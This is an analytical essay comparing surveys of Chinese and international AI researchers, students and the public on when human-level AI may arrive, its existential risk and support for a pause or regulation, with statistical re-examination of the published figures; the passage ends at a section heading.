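The ratio between Asian graduates and everyone else could have been the same in 2023 as in 2016. For North American graduates, the only repeat figure is from 2019, when the ratio fell from 2.9 to 1.6 while the overall date barely moved. That fall may be partly due to chance. The two coefficients differ by 0.58, with a standard error of about 0.31 if the samples were independent, which is just short of the usual threshold for significance. The team had also made the target easier, which could have affected the two groups differently. Large differences found in small samples often shrink when a survey is repeated, and both groups in 2016 were small.

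Grace and colleagues include regional differences among the patterns that stayed constant over the years. The direction of the gap did stay constant, but their article doesn't give the regional dates needed to show that its size did too. Any such dates would also depend on the choices about fitting and averaging curves that Adamczewski examined. Regional dates from the 2022 round would be especially useful. The overall date that year was 2060, one year earlier than in 2016, so they would show whether the gap had already narrowed before the overall date moved 13 years earlier in 2023. They would also help separate a change of opinion from a change in who answered, although the regional mix changed too little to explain the earlier overall date. Asian graduates were 32% of respondents in the 2016 regional chart and 39% in the 2023 one.

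Respondents became somewhat more aware that researchers disagree. In 2023, 44% thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, down from more than half in 2016. Another 46% thought they disagreed a moderate amount, and 10% a lot.

### The December 2024 round

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. It received 2,052 replies and analyzed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The 50% date for HLMI was 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 round, and the date for full automation of labor was 2098, down from 2116.

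Those dates combine respondents from all regions, so they don't show whether Asian graduates still expected HLMI sooner than everyone else. The overall expected wait for HLMI fell from 24 years to 18. If the ratio between the two groups' waits stayed as it was in 2023, the gap between them would have shrunk from 11 years to about 8. If the gap stayed at 11 years, their relative disagreement would have grown. A regional figure for this round would need to be fairly precise to distinguish these two cases.

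The answers were also more than 18 months old when the results appeared, and they predate the advances of 2025 and 2026.

### Risk answers by region

Grace and colleagues break down some of the 2023 risk answers by the region where respondents earned their first degree. The table shows the median answers, first for the five long-run outcomes of HLMI and then for the questions on extinction.

| | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
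|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| HLMI on balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| HLMI neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| HLMI on balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| HLMI extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% | 5% | 5% (Europe) |

Asian graduates gave slightly higher probabilities than other respondents to good outcomes from HLMI, and a slightly lower probability to an outcome that was bad on balance. Their median for an extremely bad outcome was the same as other respondents', but their median for extinction or severe disempowerment was twice as high. These answers don't fit the common assumption that people who expect advanced AI soon are enthusiasts who discount its dangers.

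The doubled median may overstate the regional difference. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, such as 5% or 10%, so a median can jump from one to the other when only a few respondents change their answers. When the 2023 survey asked about extinction from AI advances in general, 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, and the median was 5%. When it asked about extinction from a human failure to control AI systems, 51% did, and the median was 10%. The regional difference in this share could be equally small or much larger, but Grace and colleagues do not report the share for each region.

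Asian graduates' earlier dates for HLMI probably explain little of the difference. The extinction questions don't tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, so someone who expects it sooner has a reason to give a higher probability, especially in the version limited to 100 years. Suppose two people both think that HLMI would carry a 5% risk of extinction, but one thinks it 95% likely to arrive within a century and the other 70% likely. Their estimates of the chance of extinction from HLMI in that period would be about 4.8% and 3.5%, a much smaller gap than the one between 10% and 5%.

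The 2019 survey found no clear link between when respondents expected human-level machine intelligence and how good or bad they expected it to be for humanity. Zhang and colleagues' fullest regression included a score for this expectation, from −2 for extremely bad to 2 for extremely good. The coefficient was −0.028 with a standard error of 0.123, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result covers respondents from all regions, so a relationship could still exist among Chinese graduates, but it is a reason not to infer views on risk from views on timing.

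The regional difference on extinction is fairly ordinary compared with other differences in the 2023 sample. Respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the question gave a median of 9%, while those who had thought little or very little about it gave 5%. The median was 5% for researchers in both industry and academia. Grace and colleagues take the similarity of answers across regions and workplaces as strong evidence that most AI researchers saw a more than trivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. The regional medians support that claim for Asian graduates at least as well as for anyone else, but they don't show what Chinese graduates in particular thought.

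The article has no regional breakdown for two other sets of answers that would bear on the comparison with China. When respondents across all regions rated their concern about eleven scenarios, 86% thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. In 2023, 70% of all respondents also wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did.

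According to Portfolio, the whole sample's median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10% in the 2024 round, matching the figure Asian graduates gave a year earlier. The rise may again reflect a fairly small shift in opinion, since only just over half of respondents, across all versions of the question, gave a probability of at least 10%. The 26% who gave at least 25% are stronger evidence of serious concern, since an answer that high is unlikely to be a token acknowledgment that the risk isn't zero.

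## The 2021 questionnaire on strong AI in China

Yi Zeng and Kang Sun asked people in China about risk, whereas the published results of the conference surveys do not report Chinese graduates' answers on risk separately. Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and directs its International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. He also founded the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, where Sun is a research fellow.

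The researchers collected answers from 18 May to 14 July 2021 and published the results in March 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject familiar. They argue in the foreword that the delay does no harm. Terms such as "strong AI" were less widely known in 2021, so they think the answers better reflect what respondents originally thought. But people who had rarely met the term had probably given it little thought, which weakens the data.

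Chinese experts were not yet discussing the matter much either. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023) reproduces the summary of a study by Concordia Consulting, a Beijing group that works on AI safety. According to the summary, the GPT-3 language model prompted more Chinese academics to discuss the risks of advanced AI in 2020, but the country's two top AI conferences did not hold dedicated sessions on the topic until later.

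### Respondents

The questionnaire, which Zeng and Sun shared openly and on WeChat, had 13 questions. Respondents were anonymous and could skip any question. The team rejected 17 of the 1,049 questionnaires as invalid, leaving 1,032. The head counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Occupation | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI scholars | 14.15% | 146 |
| AI research and development | 14.73% | 152 |
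| Other natural sciences | 27.33% | 282 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 5.33% | 55 |
| Other professions | 38.47% | 397 |

About 298 respondents, or 29%, worked on AI, so any figure for all respondents mostly describes people outside the field. Some of the roughly 298 were probably students, since Zeng and Sun say they mainly surveyed "young and middle-aged AI-related students and scholars".

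Of the 1,032 respondents, 63 stand out in the results because they held honors, such as fellowships, from leading Chinese AI bodies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and three professional associations (for computing, AI and automation) invited them to take part.

### Whether strong AI is possible, desirable and dangerous

| Question | All respondents | AI professionals | Honored experts |
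|---|---|---|---|
| Can strong AI be achieved? | About the same as AI professionals | Over 76% | 80.65% |
| Should it be developed? | 77.13% | More than the 63.64% of humanities and social science scholars | 79.03% |
| Does it pose an existential risk? | 68.41% | Less than in other fields | 72.13% |

The share of respondents who thought strong AI achievable probably understates how many considered it technically possible. Zeng and Sun asked why it might not be achieved and sorted the reasons into two groups. Some respondents thought the technology could not achieve it, while others thought its risks and ethical problems should restrict its development. People in the second group were answering whether strong AI should be allowed, and may have had no doubt that it could be built.

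Scholars in the humanities and social sciences were the least willing to see strong AI developed. Zeng and Sun conclude that they were more concerned about ethics and safety. Of the 55 in this group, 35 said yes. The sample is small, but the gap of 14 percentage points between them and everyone else is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

AI professionals were less likely than people in other fields to say yes to the question about existential risk. The overall figure of 68.41% therefore overstates the share among respondents who worked on AI, the group the international surveys are meant to measure.

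The share among the honored experts was higher than in the whole sample (72.13% versus 68.41%). This seems to break the pattern, but the difference is too small to mean much. The honored experts' reasons included the lack of trustworthy guarantees, the chance that a machine might develop self-awareness, and competition with humans for resources.

The 72.13% corresponds to 44 people out of 61, so two of the 63 experts probably skipped the question. One way to judge how far chance could have moved the figure is to ask which true shares, *p*, are compatible with it. By the usual 95% standard, a true share is compatible if it differs from 44/61 by no more than

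1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/61).

Shares from about 60% to about 82% pass. At *p* = 0.60, the allowed distance is 12.3 percentage points and the actual distance is 12.1, so 60% just passes. The share for all respondents is well inside this range. If two of the 44 experts had answered no instead, the experts' share would have been 68.9%, almost the same as the share for all respondents.

The calculation accounts only for chance. It treats the 61 as a random sample of senior Chinese AI experts, which they were not, and it cannot correct for any differences between experts who accepted the invitation and those who ignored it. It is safer to say only that a clear majority of the honored experts who replied saw an existential risk, and that there is no sign they were more or less worried than the other respondents.

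### The claim that Chinese respondents expect strong AI later

Zeng and Sun base their claim of a delay on the 89.08% of all respondents, and 87.88% of the AI professionals, who chose "after 2120" or an earlier date for strong AI. They compare these figures with a foreign survey in which, as they describe it, 90% of AI scholars put the date around 2109 and 90% of robotics scholars leaned toward 2118. Since 2120 is later than 2109, they conclude that Chinese scholars may be less positive about when strong AI will arrive.

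The foreign figures come from *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017). In early 2017, Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, surveyed 200 authors from two AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. He asked them by what years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machine intelligence that met Müller and Bostrom's definition. The median answers for a 90% chance were 2109 among the AI experts and 2118 among the robotics experts. Half of the AI experts, not 90% of them, gave 2109 or an earlier year.

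| | Zeng and Sun | Walsh |
|---|---|---|
| What each person gave | One answer from a list of dates | Three dates, for chances of 10%, 50% and 90% |
| What the figure near 90% counts | People who chose any date at all | The chance that each expert was asked to consider |
| Year that goes with it | None | 2109 (AI), 2118 (robotics) |

The Chinese total of 89.08% is the share of respondents who thought strong AI would ever arrive. It has no year attached because it includes those who answered "after 2120", which has no end date. The total would be the same if everyone counted in it had chosen 2030 or if everyone had chosen "after 2120", so it does not indicate whether the group expects strong AI early or late.

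Walsh's medians of 2109 and 2118 are less exact than they look. His list of dates stopped at 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never", and he estimated medians by interpolating between the nearest dates. Both medians are later than 2100, so they depend on the year he assigned to "after 2100", which he does not state.

Even read correctly, Walsh's 90% dates are a poor match for the Chinese question. Zeng and Sun asked when people expected strong AI to be developed, and someone who answers with a single year is more likely to mean a 50% chance by that year than a 90% chance. Using Walsh's median dates for a 50% chance, 2061 and 2065, moves the foreign benchmark about half a century earlier.

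The comparison also depends on which foreign group is used. Walsh also surveyed 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a news website, most of whom were presumably not experts. Their median forecasts were 2039 for a 50% chance and 2060 for a 90% chance, decades earlier than the experts'. Since 71% of Zeng and Sun's respondents worked outside AI, these readers are arguably the better comparison for the whole sample, but the wrong one for the AI professionals in it.

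The comparison between Chinese and foreign experts is also limited because Walsh reports where his newspaper readers lived but not where his experts did. Some of the conference authors may well have been Chinese.

### What the answers on dates do support

Most respondents to Zeng and Sun's questionnaire did not expect strong AI within ten years. Respondents chose 2050 most often, followed by "after 2120." Because these two answers are at least 70 years apart, no single date would describe the group well.

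Zeng and Sun also write that more participants thought strong AI could not be achieved before 2050. If this means more than half, the median answer was 2050 or later. The even-odds dates from Walsh's AI experts (2061) and from Zhang and colleagues (2060) fall within that range, so the Chinese median could have been ten years earlier, the same or much later. Strong AI also included superintelligence, so somewhat later dates would not by themselves have shown that Chinese respondents were more skeptical.

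Comparing the 2021 Chinese answers with foreign forecasts from 2023 or later would be misleading. The overall forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which alone could make the Chinese answers look late.

The totals properly measure only how many people ruled out strong AI. The 89.08% for all respondents fits 914 of 1,026 answers, and the 87.88% for AI professionals fits 261 of 297. The remaining 10.9% and 12.1% apparently chose "never". Zeng and Sun stress that scientists and engineers were more likely to say never than scholars in the humanities and people in other professions. The difference between AI professionals and all other respondents is slight. If these counts are right, 10.4% of the others said never, and the gap of 1.7 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of 2.2.

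A foreign poll from 2016 allows a fairer comparison because it offered similar choices. Walsh reports that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading professional society, when superintelligence would be achieved. Of the 80 who replied, 25% said never. The Fellows were more skeptical than Zeng and Sun's AI professionals, but Etzioni asked only about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than human-level AI. Zeng and Sun describe the 75% who gave a date as close to their own finding that over 76% of AI professionals thought strong AI achievable.

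The two Chinese figures are not fully consistent. Just over 76% of AI professionals said that strong AI could be achieved, so nearly 24% did not, yet only 12% chose "never" when asked for a date. Up to one in eight therefore seem to have doubted that strong AI was achievable but still given a date. Some of them may have chosen "after 2120" as a polite way of saying no, in which case that answer is a poor guide to when they expected strong AI.

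Zeng and Sun's clearest timing result for experts comes from a different question, which asked the honored experts for the highest animal level that autonomous AI could reach by 2030. Autonomous AI here means a system that adapts to challenges in its environment. The percentages match whole numbers of respondents out of 62.

| Highest level by 2030 | Experts |
|---|---|
| Not achievable before 2030 | 17 |
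| *C. elegans* (a tiny worm) | 5 |
| Fruit fly | 13 |
| Zebrafish | 5 |
| Rat | 10 |
| Marmoset (a small monkey) | 5 |
| Human | 3 |
| Impossible to achieve | 4 |

Only three of the 62 experts thought human-level AI was possible within nine years. In Etzioni's poll, a rough foreign parallel, none of the 80 Fellows expected superintelligence within ten years. These results are too close to tell apart, and human-level AI is an easier target than superintelligence. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the senior Chinese experts had longer timelines than the Fellows.

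The 2021 questionnaire neither contradicts nor confirms the regional gap in timelines found in the AI Impacts surveys. The apparent contradiction comes from a total that is not tied to any date.

### Why people wanted something they called an existential risk

Of the 1,032 respondents, 796 (77.13%) said that strong AI should be developed and 706 (68.41%) said that it poses an existential risk. These answers total 1,502, so at least 470 people gave both. They make up at least 46% of the sample and two thirds of those who saw an existential risk. At least 31 of the 62 honored experts also held both views.

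A respondent could consistently answer yes to the risk question and say that strong AI should be developed. The answers don't show how likely respondents thought the disaster was, or when and under what conditions they wanted strong AI developed. Someone could want it after decades of safety research and also think that building it carelessly could end humanity. Most respondents expected strong AI to take more than ten years, so they may have thought there was time for that research, although nobody asked them about this.

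When Zeng and Sun asked respondents to describe the benefits of strong AI in their own words, 73% named some, 4% thought the benefits were nonexistent, unclear or outweighed by the harms, and 23% left the question blank. The most common answer was that machines would raise productivity by replacing or strengthening human abilities. Others mentioned dangerous work and the exploration of unknown fields, and the honored experts added the prevention of natural disasters.

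Concordia Consulting offered a different explanation. The summary in *New report on the state of AI safety in China* notes that one survey, evidently Zeng and Sun's, found that the Chinese public and AI scholars saw existential risks in AGI but still wanted it developed. Concordia infers that both groups think the risks are controllable.

The answers on coexistence partly support this. About 69% of respondents thought that strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans, and about the same share thought that humans were willing to do so. (Zeng and Sun give the figures as 68.51% and 68.99% but are inconsistent about which is which.) At least 37% of the sample must have said both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that it can coexist harmoniously with humans, so these respondents evidently thought disaster was avoidable.

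However, when Zeng and Sun asked what risks strong AI poses, the most common worry was that it would be uncontrollable, and they report that even people who favored development were concerned about these issues. The answers suggest that many respondents hoped the risks could be controlled, not that they believed this had been or would be done. Concordia itself describes the available surveys as outdated and limited in participation, with questions that often lack precision.

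Chinese scientists were making a similar argument in print at the time. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warned that humanity might face major safety risks once AGI arrives, because of models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the possibility of an autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. They proposed assessing such systems by their abilities, motives and behavior, and giving them human values. They also recommended that China train more researchers in strong AI. One coauthor was Huang Tiejun, the head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whom Zeng and Sun thank for joining their early discussions and helping them reach other organizations. These scientists saw the danger as a reason to do more research on strong AI, so a respondent who shared their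 view would have answered yes to both questions.

### The 2023 questionnaire on the pause letter

Two years later, Zeng and Sun had a concrete proposal to ask about. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Zeng signed it, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a review of Chinese statements on AI risk by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns on the danger of human extinction from AI. He also signed a later statement on AI risk by the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit.

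Zeng, Sun and two colleagues ran an anonymous online questionnaire and reported the results in *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. By 4 April, 566 people in most of China's provinces had answered. They were unusually well informed, since 92% had heard of giant AI models and 85% had used products built on them.

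| Answer on the six-month pause | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Support it for systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% | 155 |
| Support it for all large AI models | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not support it | 30.57% | 173 |
| Do not believe it would be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| Not accounted for in the results | 6.89% | 39 |

The team summarized this as three camps of roughly equal size. An equally fair summary is that 33% backed some pause and 60% did not, though people who expected a pause to fail may still have been worried. Some respondents thought a real stop was impossible, and one called the letter "just a show". Others who rejected a pause thought large models were overrated and would never have the abilities people feared.

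Support for a pause on systems beyond GPT-4 was slightly lower among people who worked on AI, who had the most to lose from it. More than 24% of those who worked on large models or other areas of AI supported this pause, or more than 27% including those who wanted to pause all large models. Opposition was more concentrated among large-model practitioners, 45.71% of whom did not support the pause, compared with 30.57% of all respondents.

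The team describes that last figure inconsistently. In one passage 45.71% is the share of practitioners who opposed the pause, and in another it is the share of opponents who were practitioners. Only the first reading fits the numbers, because 32 of 70 practitioners is 45.71%, while no whole number out of the 173 opponents gives that percentage. With only 70 practitioners, the margin of error is also wide, at about 12 percentage points either way.

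The respondents agreed far more about regulation. Asked whether an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large AI model used in social services, 90.81% said yes. Support was 81.43% among large-model practitioners and 93.22% among other AI professionals. Of those who opposed the pause, 82.66% also wanted a mandatory framework. The psychologists and cognitive scientists all said yes, but judging by the percentages for that group, it may have had as few as 17 members.

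The 2023 answers resemble those of 2021, when most respondents wanted strong AI and also considered it dangerous. In 2023, 86% thought that continued work on large models would benefit society, and respondents who supported a pause mentioned loss of control and threats to human existence among their reasons. The two questionnaires do not establish a trend, because they asked different people different questions. A person can believe in an existential risk and still think that a six-month pause is the wrong remedy, so the 68% who saw such a risk in 2021 and the 33% who backed a pause in 2023 do not show that concern fell.

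The team overstated its data when it wrote that respondents regarded a mandatory framework as the key to solving the problem, because respondents had said only that they supported one. The team did not ask whether a framework would be enough, or whether it should cover models that companies train but do not use in social services, such as the unreleased systems the letter was about.

TIME (2023) described the result still more broadly, reporting in an article on Zeng that he had surveyed "the Chinese public" and that 91% supported mandatory safety and ethics frameworks for AI models. The article omitted the limit to social services, and its "Chinese public" was 566 people who answered an online questionnaire in the week after the letter.

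## The 2024 survey of Tsinghua and Peking University students

A year after the pause letter, two Peking University students, Corvino and Li (2024), surveyed a much narrower group than Zeng and Sun had. *Survey*, their article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, reports the answers of 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. Most of the students expected AI to do more good than harm, and they ranked it last among possible causes of human extinction. In 2021, by contrast, 68% of Zeng and Sun's respondents had said that strong AI poses an existential risk.

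### Recruitment and questions

Corvino and Li ran the survey from 18 to 20 April 2024 on the two universities' Treehole platforms, which only current students can use. Participants submitted their WeChat IDs to receive a random payment of 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80), and the IDs prevented anyone from answering twice with one account. Participants also named their university, and Corvino and Li used IP addresses to exclude people from outside the two institutions. These checks were stricter than those for the 2021 questionnaire, which anyone with the link could answer.

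The students were a convenience sample. Corvino and Li do not say how many people saw the invitation, so the response rate is unknown, and students who rarely used Treehole had little chance of taking part. The margin of error for a random sample of this size, about three percentage points, therefore understates the uncertainty.

Corvino and Li checked the sample only for gender balance. Neither university publishes its gender ratio, so they estimated one of about 60 men to 40 women from departmental announcements, blog posts and other websites. Since 59.7% of respondents were men, they decided that they did not need to weight the answers. The sample could still have too many engineers or too few first-year students.

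The article gives conflicting sample sizes for the two universities. Its summary lists 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, but the percentages in its methods note put more students at Tsinghua. The difference is too small to affect the results.

Corvino and Li modeled their nine questions on earlier polls, most closely on one by Rethink Priorities, an American think tank. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) describes that poll, which surveyed 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023. It included counterparts to the questions Corvino and Li asked students about daily worry, the causes of extinction and smarter-than-human AI. Other questions resemble those asked by the polling company YouGov and by Monmouth University (2023), which interviewed 805 American adults by telephone in January 2023.

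### What the students answered

| Question | Agreed or worried | Neutral or uncertain | Disagreed or not worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 17.5% | 32.6% |
| Large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35.2% | 21% | 43.3% |
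| Worried about the effects of AI in daily life | 31.2% | 20.1% | 49.1% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 25.7% | 13.6% | 60.7% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 19.0% | 63.7% |

Some rows do not add up to exactly 100%. The web version's opening summary is missing some digits, so it gives support for regulation as 31% and the answer on cooperation as 7%. The PDF edition of China Brief (2024), the Jamestown publication that carried the article, has the full figures of 85.31% and 60.7%.

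In the survey, 60.7% of respondents disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation" between China and the United States. Corvino and Li take this to mean that these students believe safe AI depends on the two countries working together. Most of them probably meant that, but a student who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments did would also have disagreed.

When the students ranked the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) received the fewest first-place votes and the lowest total score. Nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics all ranked higher.

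Students also ranked the risks from AI itself that concerned them most. Surveillance or loss of privacy received the most first choices (26.6%), followed by existential risk, ahead of misinformation, wealth inequality, political tension, bias and the welfare of AI systems. When Corvino and Li combined all the rankings, misinformation rose to second and existential risk fell to third. This suggests that a minority of students ranked existential risk first and many others ranked it lower. It also complicates the headline that students were unconcerned, since they ranked existential risk above several problems that AI already causes.

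Men were somewhat more optimistic than women, with 82.9% and 75.8% expecting more good than harm.

### Comparisons with American polls

Corvino and Li conclude that the students worried less about an existential threat from AI than people in Europe and the United States. Every poll they cite on such worries is American, so their evidence does not cover Europe. These polls also surveyed adults of all ages, and most took place about a year before the student survey.

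| Question | Students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | 80% | 48% (Elsey and Moss), 9% (Monmouth University) |
| Government regulation | 85% | 70% (Elsey and Moss), 55% (Monmouth University) |
| Six-month pause | 35% | 51% (Elsey and Moss), 57% to 61% (YouGov) |
| Worry in daily life | 31% | 28% (Elsey and Moss) |
| AI more intelligent than humans | 50% | 67% (Elsey and Moss) |
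| Worry about a threat to humanity | 17% | 55% (Monmouth University), 46% (YouGov) |

The difference in optimism is large by any of these figures, but its size depends on how the American survey worded its question and answers. Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves and offered "about equal amounts of harm and good" as an answer, which 46% chose. Elsey and Moss offered more gradations, and far more of their respondents leaned toward good. Corvino and Li preferred a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which asked the same question in many countries and found that 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans thought the benefits of AI outweighed the drawbacks. The Chinese figure is close to the students' 80%, so their optimism was apparently not limited to elite universities.

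The results on a pause are easier to compare. YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three wordings. Among those who saw the simplest, which gave no arguments for or against a pause, 57% were in favor and 22% were opposed. The students' question also gave no arguments, and 35% of students were in favor and 43% were opposed. Their support was close to the 33% who backed some form of pause in the Chinese questionnaire of April 2023.

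Nearly the same share of students and Americans reported definite daily worry, at 31% and 28%. Corvino and Li emphasize that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all, compared with 49% of the students. But only the students could choose a neutral answer, and a fifth of them did.

Corvino and Li also considered it distinctive that the students were optimistic about AI and still wanted it regulated, since optimists elsewhere tend to want less regulation. Elsey and Moss found that Americans who expected more good than harm were more likely to oppose regulation, but that finding compares individuals within a group, while Corvino and Li use totals for the whole group of students. At least 65% of the students must have been both optimistic and in favor of regulation, but the optimists may still have been less supportive of it than the pessimists. Age matters too, since Monmouth University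 found that 76% of Americans under 35 supported a federal AI regulator, much closer to the students' 85% than the 55% among all adults.

Corvino and Li's question about extinction is closer to one from Monmouth University than to the YouGov question they say it closely follows. The English version they print asks how worried the students were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race". Monmouth's wording is nearly the same, but refers to a threat to "the existence of" the human race. In that poll, 55% were very or somewhat worried, as were 46% of people aged 18 to 34. YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, which 44% of Americans called very or somewhat likely.

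The students were less worried about this threat than Americans were, and the choice of American poll hardly affects that conclusion. A later poll, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), found 43% of Americans very or somewhat concerned in November, five months before the student survey. Even if every neutral student had answered that they were worried, only 36% of students would have been worried, below all of the American figures. The gap is probably smaller than the raw figures suggest, because the American scales counted mild worry.

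### How far the results apply to researchers

Corvino and Li report some results by gender and by university but none by field of study. Their sample presumably included future lawyers, historians and physicists as well as future AI researchers.

Tsinghua students were less likely than Peking University students to think that AI would ever become more intelligent than humans. Corvino and Li point out that Tsinghua is more oriented toward science and that its students reported more familiarity with AI. Technical knowledge might have made them more skeptical, but comparing the universities is a poor test of this, because the two differ in other ways and the comparison groups computer science students at Peking University with the less technical students.

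Future AI researchers could have had very different views from the other students without changing the totals much. About 178 of the 1,028 students (17%) were worried that AI could threaten humanity. If 103 of the students were going to become AI researchers and 30% of them were worried, the same total would mean that 16% of the other students were worried. The total is also consistent with all 103 being worried, or none of them.

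Other surveys give conflicting evidence about which way the difference would go. Zeng and Sun found AI professionals less convinced of an existential risk than people in other fields. In the 2023 questionnaire from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, people outside AI were generally more concerned, and psychologists and cognitive scientists were the most likely to expect large models to have a negative effect on society, at 23.5%. This suggests that the future researchers among the students were less worried than their classmates. Among Americans, though, YouGov found that 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought more about the question gave higher estimates of the risk.

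The survey also provides little evidence about timelines. Half of the students expected AI to become more intelligent than humans "one day", which could mean 2030 or 2300. Corvino and Li compare this with the 2021 questionnaire and write that around 90% of its respondents believed strong AI would appear only after 2120. They misread the figure, because the 90% is the share who chose any date. They also describe the 2021 respondents as students and scholars in AI-related fields, although most worked outside AI.

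The students overlap with one of the populations in the AI Impacts surveys, because those who took their first degree at either university and later publish at a major conference would count as Chinese-educated researchers. The student survey is therefore better evidence about the environment these researchers come from than about their professional judgment.

### Why the students' ranking does not contradict the 2021 answer

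A single person could consistently rank AI last among threats to humanity, as the students did, and answer yes to the 2021 question.

Suppose a student thinks that nuclear war has a 4% chance of ending humanity, the three other causes 3% each, and AI 1%. She would rank AI last but could still say that it poses an existential risk, because 1% is not zero. A student who put AI at 10% and every other cause at 15% would also rank AI last, as would one who considered it harmless. The ranking depends on how AI compares with the other causes, while the yes-or-no answer depends on whether the student thinks the risk is high enough to mention.

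American polls show both patterns. In Elsey and Moss's poll, AI also came last among the five named threats, with 4% calling it the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. Yet according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov found both patterns among the same respondents: 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, but AI ranked only fifth of nine threats, behind nuclear weapons at 66% and world war at a similar share.

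The same effect appears within the student survey. Existential risk received the second-most first choices when the alternatives were other harms from AI, such as bias and inequality, but AI came last when the alternatives included nuclear war.

Besides the ranking, the students' answers to a direct question about the threat also conflict with the 2021 survey. Only 17% were worried, whereas 68% said yes in 2021. Counting all the neutral students as worried would still leave a gap of 32 percentage points.

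Part of this gap probably exists because people can believe in a risk without worrying about it. Elsey and Moss point out that respondents may take a question about concern to be about how probable an outcome is, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they feel. Many of the 2021 respondents who saw a risk also thought disaster was avoidable. Only about 31% of the sample doubted that strong AI and humans could coexist harmoniously, and that group may match the worried students better than the 68% does.

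The 2021 question also specified strong AI, so people could say yes even if they doubted that such a system would ever exist. The students' question was about machines with AI in general, and a third of the students did not expect AI to surpass human intelligence. If all the worried students came from the half who did, up to 35% of that half were worried.

The subject of the question also seems to have affected which risks came to mind. When people were asked in 2021 to describe the risks of strong AI in their own words, they most often wrote about losing control of it, and many also mentioned unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor. The students chose from a list of harms from AI, and surveillance, an existing use of AI that they would know from daily life, came first.

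The two surveys had no identically worded questions, so their results cannot distinguish these explanations from a real change of opinion between 2021 and 2024, or from the difference between students at two elite universities and the mixed group who answered Zeng and Sun's survey.

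## Who answered and who was missed

Nobody has surveyed a random sample of Chinese AI researchers. Existing results can be biased because the sampling frame, the list from which organizers draw invitations, omits some researchers, and because many people on the list don't reply.

### Who was on the list

The conference surveys all drew on the previous year's authors at leading venues.

| Survey | People invited | Replies | Reply rate |
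|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2019 | Authors at two conferences | 524 | 20% |
| 2022 | Random half of authors at two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | Authors at six venues | 2,052 | 10% |

All these venues publish in English, so the list omits scientists who publish only in Chinese journals. It also omits engineers who train models at Chinese companies but write no papers. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey team thought its sample probably had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

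Company researchers who do publish are also less likely to reply. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the share of people working in industry was 61% as high among respondents as among non-respondents. Industry and academic respondents both gave a median 5% chance of extinction, so the imbalance probably had little effect on that result. This comparison doesn't show what engineers who never publish would have answered.

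The 2023 invitations did not reach about 15% of the authors on the survey's list. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 messages bounced or failed. Grace and colleagues do not say which countries the unreached authors worked in.

Zeng and Sun's open questionnaire had no such list. It did reach people whom the conference surveys leave out, such as developers who don't publish. But nobody knows how many people saw the link, so although 1,049 questionnaires were collected, nobody can calculate a reply rate or compare the people who answered with those who didn't.

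### Where people studied and where they work

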